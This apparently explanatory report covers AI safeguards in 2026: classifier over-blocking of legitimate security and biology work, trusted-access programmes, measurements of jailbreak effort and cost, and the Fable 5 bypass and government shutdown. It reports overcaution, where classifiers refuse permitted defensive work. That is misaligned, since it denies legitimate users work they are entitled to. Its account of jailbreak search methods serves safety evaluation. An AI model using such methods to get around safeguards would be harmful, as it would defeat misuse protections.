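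Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, and news reports differ on what changed in cybersecurity. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports 60% fewer false positives, whereas Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports roughly 60% fewer cyber-related interventions per session for some users, which would include justified blocks. Axios also reports 85% fewer interventions in biology. That figure probably reflects the August improvement, because Anthropic says it released Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

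The cyber reduction came partly from Anthropic's decision to let everyone search source code for flaws. In its tests, the new classifiers still flagged every request in a harmful cyber set. They blocked far fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's classifiers had, but more than Opus 5's. A language model labelled which sessions were defensive, so these results also depend on how accurately it labelled them.

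Pogorelec reports that in early testing of Fable 5.2 in November, Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1. If the year's reductions can be multiplied, cyber blocks fell to about 16% of their level at launch (0.4 × 0.4) and biology blocks to about 9% (0.15 × 0.6). This is a rough estimate, because the announced figures cover different measures and different groups of users. The reductions also don't measure how many harmful requests got through, so Anthropic's claim that the safeguards remain as robust as before needs separate evidence.

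### Complaints from defenders and biologists

Soon after the launch, Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Anthropic later listed incident response and threat hunting as benign, so at least some of these blocks were mistakes by the company's own standard.

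Defenders are especially likely to trigger a classifier because they have to describe an attack to study it. The security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) gives an example from before Fable 5. Its writer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to explain a malicious script in a software package. The script was part of a worm that targeted Claude Code. Claude Code refused and pointed the writer to the Cyber Verification Program.

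Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about malware analysis. The list of four categories classes taking malware apart as benign, but an October version of the *Cyber Verification Program* page warns that classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and advises professionals to apply for access. An analyst may therefore need verification for work that Anthropic says it does not intend to block.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the range of rerouted biology questions was "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic conceded much of the biologists' complaint in August, when it said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. OpenAI similarly acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

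The blocks can also drive away the developer's customers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces*, however, reported that cybersecurity experts had warned that Fable 5's guardrails might not be sufficient. Both criticisms could be right, since a classifier can stop honest users who describe their work plainly and still miss attackers who disguise theirs.

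### Trusted access in cybersecurity

A developer can avoid some of this trade-off by finding out who the user is. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program began with one level of access to Opus and Sonnet models. Since October 2026 it has offered three tiers and also covered Mythos models. The details below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Maximum users |
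|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days.

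Red Team Access requires more evidence. A company's in-house team must document the company's security programme, name the team's leader and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. It must also provide professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report. Anthropic aims to review these applications in two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. It reviews every Specialized Access applicant together with the US government.

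Some uses remain banned in every tier, including extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data. The programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so the normal biology blocks still apply to a verified penetration tester.

Monitoring and security rules partly replace the safeguards that Anthropic lifts. By default, Anthropic stores users' data to look for misuse, and people review exchanges that automated systems flag. The two higher tiers require background checks, devices controlled by the organisation and phishing-resistant login. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

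One exception to this monitoring is that organisations already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption when they join the programme, as long as they use the models only for internal work. These organisations get looser safeguards, and investigators will have no stored record to examine later. Anthropic plans to replace this arrangement with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will run automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own systems.

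Defenders can also benefit from a dangerous model without using it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run the model for customers and return only specific results, such as a security alert or a suggested patch, so customers cannot ask it for an exploit. One such product, Claude Security, scans a customer's code and lists flaws with suggested repairs. That list would still be useful to someone who had stolen the code, so this protection also depends on knowing whose code it is.

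### Life sciences, and OpenAI's programmes

Biologists have a separate route, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. OpenAI's life-science programme is open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. Before granting access to a less restricted service, OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls, among other factors. These controls matter because dangerous biology usually requires a laboratory, and they affect what staff can do there.

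Anthropic and OpenAI have similar schemes for cybersecurity, according to a bubbles.town post by a user who had enrolled in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. The schemes differ in what vetted users receive. Anthropic loosens the safeguards on models that it also sells to the public, sometimes under another name. OpenAI reserved a separately named model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for vetted users, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*.

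Both arrangements let a private company decide which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that this creates a new centre of power in an industry where competitive advantage used to come mainly from talent, data and infrastructure.

### Matching credentials to risks

Wybitul's 2025 proposal would apply the idea of trusted access to each answer. It has three steps:

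1. The developer defines risk categories, such as advanced virology, and publishes the credentials that each one requires.
2. A classifier decides whether the model's answer belongs to one of those categories.
3. The system checks whether the user has the required credentials, and stops the answer if not.

Under this scheme, if a member of a recognised research institute asked which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise, the model would answer. If an unverified user asked the same question, the model would instead explain how to qualify. In borderline cases the model would keep answering, but the system would record more and review the exchange later. The model would still refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone.

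Wybitul suggests starting with only two categories of request. Ordinary questions would need no verification. Requests involving advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis or advanced cybersecurity would require the user to have an organisational email address and the organisation to confirm that the user belongs to it. Outside companies that already verify identities would do the verification.

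The proposal also includes an untested way to detect risky subjects. The developer would train small modules inside the model to hold specialist knowledge, each with a gate that opens when a request requires that knowledge. When a gate opened, the system would check the user's credentials. Wybitul hopes this would avoid a weakness of separate classifiers, which may understand less than the model they monitor. Researchers have used the underlying training method, gradient routing, in smaller models, but Wybitul says it still needs testing in large ones.

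A related proposal for biology, *Know Your Scientist* (2026), borrows from banks' checks against money laundering. Research institutions would vouch for their scientists, software would compare the model's output with known biological sequences, and monitoring would look for behaviour that did not fit a user's declared research. The proposal's advocates say existing institutions could start using it without new laws.

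Any such scheme is vulnerable to stolen accounts. Matching credentials to subjects limits the damage, since a virologist's account would not unlock exploit writing. Shorter-lived access keys also help. Anthropic's Defense Access currently requires organisations to replace their keys at least every seven days, so a key stolen at a random moment would work for another three and a half days on average. An AI system working without a break could do a lot in that time. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will ban long-lived keys in this tier and require phishing-resistant login.

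Insiders are harder to stop because they pass the identity check under their real identities. If 500 organisations each filled their 75 places in Red Team Access, and one approved user in 10,000 intended to misuse it, about four people would have both the intention and the access. (The number of organisations and the rate of misuse are invented.) Background checks might exclude some of them. Monitoring might catch others, but an insider's misuse can look very much like their job. Credentials show who a user is, but not whether a given task is authorised. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone approves each test, but a general promise made when applying does not prove that a later request is part of an approved test.

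Credentials also favour people who already have recognised positions, as Wybitul acknowledges. A rule based on institutional affiliation would exclude even a highly skilled independent researcher. Anthropic admits individuals, but only to Defense Access and only on a paid plan. A small testing firm without the usual industry credentials must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. Location also matters, because Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are reasonable precautions against misuse, but they can leave honest defenders in some countries with weaker tools than the attackers they face.

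The remaining problem is privacy. Users have to hand over identity documents, and the records of their work may contain unpublished research or details of flaws that a client has not yet repaired. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns that, because Anthropic retains data for 30 days, a government might be able to see what is kept for safety monitoring. Having an outside company check identities would keep the documents away from the AI developer. Storing the records with the customer would reduce the number of copies, but the monitoring software would still have to read them.

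## How much effort does it take to get past today's safeguards?

Classifiers and access checks offer little protection if an attacker can get around them in ten minutes. Testers measure the effort needed to get around them in several ways. A success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer, is easy to compare across models but depends heavily on which attacks the testers choose. Expert hours, the working time a skilled red-teamer needs to find a jailbreak, are closer to what a real attacker faces, but they vary with the person and often come from a single case. A cost in dollars usually covers only the model use needed to find a jailbreak by automated search, not the skill and time needed to build the search tools.

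The hours and dollars needed also depend on what testers count as a universal jailbreak. In Anthropic's 2026 bounty programme, a universal jailbreak had to produce detailed answers to all eight test questions. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, requires success on at least 75% of 72 requests in one domain. Suppose a jailbreak has a 75% chance of working on any request, and each try is independent. It would meet FAR.AI's standard about half the time or more, but its chance of answering all eight of Anthropic's questions on the first try is 0.75⁸, or about 10%. With three tries at each question, that chance rises to 88%. Two studies testing the same attack on the same model can therefore disagree about whether it is a universal jailbreak.

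*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common scale for jailbreaks, modelled on the severity scores that security teams give to software flaws. The scale is based on how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). Severity is a different standard from universality. Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but less severe ones may still exist.

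### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacks models in cooperation with their developers. By December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The institute calls a jailbreak universal if it works across a range of harmful requests. These jailbreaks reliably produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

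Some systems took much longer to break than others. The institute tested two unnamed models, released six months apart, with requests for help with biological misuse. On the older model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and exploit a publicly known weakness, and the attack worked on 98% of requests. On the newer one, an expert needed more than seven hours to develop a new, complex attack, which worked on 89%.

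This is roughly a 40-fold increase, but seven hours is only one working day. At an illustrative rate of $200 an hour, the expert's time would cost $1,400, which a criminal group could easily afford. The institute expects a novice to need far longer, so the improvement protects best against people with little skill, as long as no one more skilled shares the attack with them.

The institute's other comparisons show how much the effort needed depends on the model and subject. The times in the table are approximate. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies calls time to break a model "a pretty rough metric".

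| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two recent models from different providers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| The same model, other misuse and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

A developer's report that experts struggled for hours with its biology safeguards can be true even when its safeguards against other harmful requests take minutes to get past. Protection was uneven even within a single category of misuse, and some models answered certain harmful requests in that category without a jailbreak.

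The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that in 2026 the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model used tools to find flaws and develop exploits. This is harder than getting a single forbidden answer, because the safeguards have many chances to intervene. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and added mitigations before release, but the institute expected further red-teaming to find similar attacks.

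OpenAI also reports running an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 that used more than 700,000 hours of processor time, equivalent to about a month on 1,000 graphics processors. That is extensive testing, but it does not show how much effort an attacker would need to find a weakness that remains.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

The institute's published comparisons mostly leave out the models' names. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from FAR.AI, compares named models under nearly identical conditions. The tests, run in July 2026, covered Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

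The team assembled 67 jailbreak components, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. There are more than 100 million valid ways to combine them. Software picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500. The team tried these combinations on requests about chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

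Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team narrowed the field in three stages:

1. It tried each combination on eight requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least four.
2. It tried the survivors on 24 different requests in the same domain and kept those that worked on at least half.
3. It tried the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the domain. Those that worked on at least 75%, or 54 requests, counted as universal jailbreaks.

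A combination with a true success rate of 75% would pass the first stage about 97% of the time, so the early screening probably missed few strong jailbreaks. A combination could qualify by passing all three stages in just one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost per jailbreak found by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
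| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated above $14,000 |

The red-teamer's experience made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-guided combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. Expert guidance and random search mostly succeeded in the same domains, so Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert was exploiting the same weaknesses as random search, but more efficiently.

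A language model graded the answers. When checked against human judgements of 600 answers, it had counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes, so the totals for Grok and Gemini are more likely to be too low than too high. Missed successes could matter more for a model with a score of zero, but the human reviewers confirmed no successful attacks in a random sample of 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the same two companies as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

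The grading also did not test whether the answers were correct. The reviewers were experienced red-teamers but not weapons specialists, and they looked for answers specific enough for a specialist to check. A confident, detailed answer with a serious mistake could count as a success.

### What the dollar figures mean

The averages of $58 and $278 come from dividing what the team spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. That implies total spending of about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker may need only one jailbreak, however, and many of those found may be minor variations on the same idea. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues therefore estimate the cost for an attacker who tests combinations one at a time and stops at the first success. Leaving aside a correction for near-duplicates, the calculation is:

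**expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one works**

The estimated cost of getting past a model's safeguards depends heavily on the choice of method. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 as the cost of a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5. For the same model and domain, the appendix gives $206 for an attacker who first screens each combination cheaply and $954 for one who gives every combination the full test. The ranking of models is more reliable than the prices, because Grok 4.5 remained the cheapest to break and Gemini 3.1 Pro the next cheapest whenever the team varied the assumptions.

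The prices also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They cover payments to the model's provider, but not the expertise needed to build the tools or the cost of replacing any accounts the provider bans after noticing thousands of harmful requests.

For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol there were no successes to divide by, so the team calculated a lower bound. Suppose that a share *p* of all combinations are universal jailbreaks. The chance of testing *n* random combinations and finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest share that would still leave a 5% chance of finding none is:

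**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n**

After 1,000 failures, the statistical rule of three gives 95% confidence that no more than about 0.3% of combinations work. An attacker who searches at random would then have to try at least 333 on average. Timm and colleagues multiply this number by the cost of testing each combination to get a lower bound of $14,200 on the attacker's expected cost.

The bound depends on how long the team searched as well as on the safeguards. If each combination cost $10 to test (an invented price), 1,000 failures would give a bound of about $3,300, and 10,000 failures would give about $33,000 for the same model. The appendix gives the same $14,200 bound for Fable 5 in every domain and for Grok 4.5 in biology, where random search also found nothing, but this does not mean that they are equally secure. The bound is also an average, so a lucky attacker could succeed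 on the first attempt.

### Why excluding adaptive attacks matters

The red-teamer chose all 500 expert-guided combinations in advance. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which use the model's responses to improve the next attempt, because running them at this scale would have been too expensive. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where attacks chosen in advance tend to stop making progress.

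This omission hardly affects the results for Grok and Gemini, which failed the easier test. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the results don't show how much effort a determined attacker would need, because such an attacker would not give up after a fixed list of attempts. FAR.AI itself calls its leaderboard "a floor", meaning that a good result does not prove a model's safeguards are sound.

The two kinds of test gave very different results for GPT-5.6. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, while the UK institute's experts had found one in every round before the launch. OpenAI's repairs may explain part of the difference, since FAR.AI tested the released model. But the institute's experts could also develop new attacks, while FAR.AI searched only through existing components. FAR.AI's test is closer to the situation of an attacker with little skill who relies on published methods,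 and the institute's is closer to that of a well-funded group.

### Investment and general capability

The UK AI Security Institute has concluded that robustness depends mostly on the effort and money a developer puts into building, testing and deploying defences, more than on the model's capability. Davies says that some researchers once expected capability to solve much of the problem, because more capable models understand better what a request is for and so might be harder to fool.

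Part of the institute's evidence comes from a public competition to attack AI agents, which it ran with the testing company Gray Swan. It compared each model's resistance to attack with the model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The relationship was weakly positive (R² = 0.097), so differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. A more capable model can be easier to attack if it can interpret requests that the weaker classifier guarding it cannot.

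The competition shows that a model's capability explains little about how hard its safeguards are to break, but it did not measure investment in those safeguards. Stronger evidence that investment matters comes from the model that took ten minutes to break on other requests and five hours on biology. Its general capability was the same in both tests, so something else must explain the gap. One possible reason is that developers have concentrated their extra classifiers and training on biology. The institute mentions another: subjects with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend without blocking honest users.

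FAR.AI's results fit the same explanation. FAR.AI also tested Grok 4.3, the predecessor of Grok 4.5. Using expert-guided attacks, it found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, it found at least about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3. If general capability were protecting Grok 4.5, it should have been more resistant than Grok 4.3 in those domains too.

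The providers' filters followed a similar pattern when the team sent harmful requests without any jailbreak. For the more technical requests, the filters around Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 81% and 97% of biology requests before the model wrote anything, but none of the cyber requests. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters blocked 81% in both domains, and Fable 5's blocked every request in all five domains. A model can also be protected without blocking requests at this point. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters stopped only about 3% of the technical chemistry requests, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in that domain. The models themselves almost always refused the harmful requests that reached them without a jailbreak.

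If investment makes the difference, models with weaker safeguards can improve without new research. Timm and colleagues point out that developers already use suitable defences in commercial products, and that the strongest defences they tested had taken more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. Until the weaker models catch up, an attacker blocked by one model can try another.

### The latest results

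FAR.AI's and the institute's results for named models are several model releases old. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has newer figures. It reports the percentage chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards, so lower is better.

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

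These rates do not show that the new models are weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol, for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks, because a single break is much easier to achieve than a method that works on three quarters of requests. All three models were slightly easier to break on biology than on chemistry, although other tests have found biology to be the best-protected subject. The two benchmarks use different requests, which may not be equally difficult.

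Gray Swan also runs public competitions, whose participants can adapt their attacks. In the one held from 16 to 27 November, which covered 24 models, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would need about 231 attempts for an even chance of breaking the strongest model and about six for the weakest. Someone who can automate attempts could make 231 without much effort, although more attempts give the provider more opportunities to notice.

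Some people are much better than others at getting past safeguards, so attempts are not really independent. One set of Gray Swan results covers 26 models, 4,508 participants and 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke a model at all, and they averaged 133 successes each. Because the average success rate includes the many participants who never succeeded, it is a poor guide to how the safeguards would hold up against a skilled attacker.

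On 1 December 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that also takes false positives into account. *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index combines four public tests with a new one, which checks whether models still refuse under common jailbreak techniques. The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, and its results include 56 models. The testers run proprietary models with whatever protection comes with the official service, and open-weight models without separate safety classifiers, as an attacker could.

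Each model's score combines the share of harmful requests it refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals. This prevents a model from ranking first by refusing everything, but it also makes the score a poor measure of how much effort an attacker needs. Suppose, using invented weights and rates, that refusals count for two thirds of the score. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones would score 89. One that refuses 92% and answers 95% would score 93, although it lets through eight times as many harmful requests. The score is useful to a company choosing a model for its staff, but someone assessing the risk of misuse needs the two rates separately.

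Any of these results can go out of date quickly. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that models' scores on its test changed from one day to the next. It takes this as evidence that developers adjust the safeguards around a model after release.

### Do bypassed models keep their abilities?

A jailbreak is less dangerous if it also makes the model worse at the task. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. In the January 2026 classifier paper by Cunningham and colleagues, one attack cut Claude Opus 4's science score by about a third and another cut it by more than half.

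Later work suggests that defenders cannot count on jailbreaks making models less capable. Zhu, Wang and colleagues found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) that the most capable models lost little capability when jailbroken. Timm and colleagues summarise the finding as a jailbreak tax that disappears as models improve. Two of the four researchers, Zihan Wang and Jerry Wei, also worked on the January classifier paper.

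Both findings can be correct. The January figures concern an older model and two attacks that exploited a weakness in one pair of classifiers. Heavily disguising a request may also make the request harder for the model to work on, and a more capable model may handle the disguise better. The size of the loss therefore depends on both the attack and the model, and a developer would have to measure it again for each new release.

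Scores on exam questions also may not reflect performance on longer tasks. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 90% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole task 35% of the time. If a jailbreak reduces its accuracy per step to 85%, that figure falls to 20%. A small drop in test scores could therefore protect against a complicated weapons project.

The GPT-5.6 results are more worrying in this respect because they involved long tasks. According to Penligent's account, the jailbreaks that the UK institute found appeared to preserve the model's performance on public tests of offensive security. In 2025 the institute also found that models whose safeguards had been bypassed answered almost as accurately as unguarded ones. In cybersecurity an attacker can also test an exploit by running it and ask the model to correct it, so a model that makes more mistakes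 may still be useful. Someone following faulty instructions in a laboratory would take longer and spend more to find the mistakes.

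## What happened when Claude Fable 5's safeguards were bypassed?

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way to bypass some of Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and about a day later the US government forced the model off the market. It stayed off for almost three weeks. The jailbreak was not universal, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether it gave attackers anything they did not already have.

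### Release, suspension and return

The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the times, in US Eastern Time, from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected defenders |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon gives US officials its researchers' report |
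| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, about 5:30 pm | Anthropic receives a letter placing both models under export controls |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
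| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide with a new classifier |

The controls barred foreign nationals in the United States or abroad from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, argues in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* that the government wanted this result and used export law to get it. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the United States had never used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

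The order also covered Mythos 5, so a weakness in the public version's safeguards left vetted defenders without their tool for at least two weeks.

### What the bypass unlocked

Anthropic shared the Amazon report privately with Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security and helped create the Pentagon's first bug-bounty programme. In mid-June she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. She describes the report in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but did closely related defensive work. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing repairs.

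Other accounts sound more alarming. Anthropic says the bypass led Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the concerns centred on "proofs of concept", the security term for such demonstrations (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). These accounts may all describe the same output. A script that tests a repair often has to attempt the attack and check that it fails, so running it on an unrepaired system shows that the attack works.

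Moussouris concluded that the model was doing what defenders need and that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Anthropic chose her as a reader, but she says the company is not paying her, according to an article in The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quotes.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in the report. Every model Anthropic tested could write the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the year before. Dozens of security experts argued in an open letter that other models could reproduce the reported results, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The letter is weaker evidence than it seems because Moussouris says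 her fellow signatories had not yet read the report.

If Anthropic's comparison is right, the outputs in the report gave an attacker no uplift. But the comparison does not show how much the technique could have unlocked. Known flaws are an easy test, since a model may have read about them in training, and planted flaws can be easy too. Almost any capable model would do well on such a test, even if it could do far more than the others on a harder test. In the Firefox test at launch, for example, the model without its safeguards was about ten times as likely as Opus 4.8 to succeed. To show that the bypass was harmless, someone would have to use it on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. *Redeploying Fable 5* reports no such test, although Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos.

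### The government's case and Anthropic's

David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, gave the government's version in a post that Nolan describes. He said a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. When Amodei refused, Sacks said, the government reluctantly imposed the controls. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

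Officials also objected to the release itself. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary government oversight of advanced models, and Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. The clearinghouse that might have reviewed the model did not exist yet. A source close to Anthropic says the company told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, but an official says the administration asked for a delay and Anthropic declined.

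The most serious allegation, and the one with the least public evidence, is that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government suspected this, but the basis for the suspicion was unclear. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with the company.

Reports differ on what the government wanted in return for lifting the controls. Myle writes in *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks* that it demanded safeguards nobody could bypass, which security researchers consider technically impossible. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* more cautiously discusses what would follow if officials insisted on an "unhackable" model. In public, Sacks asked only for a fix for the reported problem. Whatever officials demanded in private, they lifted the controls after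 Anthropic produced a classifier that did not always block even the one technique in Amazon's report.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said it had seen evidence only of a narrow jailbreak that revealed minor, already known flaws. It said testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and fair procedures.

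*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's system card on testing by the UK AI Security Institute. Within hours, the institute developed a jailbreak that worked on single exchanges with Fable 5, and within days it extended the jailbreak to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. An attacker who started on launch day could perhaps have got as far by the time the government acted.

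Officials knew that somebody had got past the safeguards within days, and those safeguards were all that kept the public from using Mythos 5's abilities. The government was concerned about what the next person might get. Anthropic looked at what the bypass had produced, which was ordinary security work. Its argument is the better guide to the harm already done, but a report based on easy flaws could neither confirm nor rule out the government's concern. That was a reason to investigate quickly, perhaps with a short pause, but a poor reason to give Anthropic 90 minutes' notice without, by the company's account, telling it what the threat was.

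Some critics of the shutdown also blamed Anthropic. Uren (2026) says in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* that the company dismissed the warning and should simply have agreed to reassess its safeguards. The digital-rights group EFF opposed the controls but said Anthropic had contributed to the alarm by calling an earlier Mythos model too dangerous for public release.

### The repair and its cost

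Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may reveal something, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to this technique, and is weak evidence of how well the classifier would work against an attacker who changed methods.

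Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. For the tasks in Amazon's report, the repair may therefore change which model answers more than it changes what the user gets, unless the request also triggers Opus 4.8's own safeguards. The repair would matter much more for harder flaws, where Fable 5 can do things that Opus 4.8 cannot. The public evidence does not show whether the technique ever worked on those flaws.

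Fable 5 already had a wide safety margin, and Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier it added as a repair flagged harmless requests even more often during routine coding and debugging. It didn't publish a figure for the increase, so nobody outside the company can weigh it against the benefit.

Moussouris had predicted that any fix would hamper defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she says that defenders do routine coding and debugging every day, and that most of the organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos. Attackers can use foreign and open-weight models that US export controls do not cover. Her argument is strongest for simple flaws, which those models can already find, and weaker for difficult ones, where blocking Fable 5 could deny attackers a capability they cannot yet get elsewhere.

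Anthropic later moved some way towards her position by letting anyone use Fable 5.1 to search source code for flaws, which is much of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

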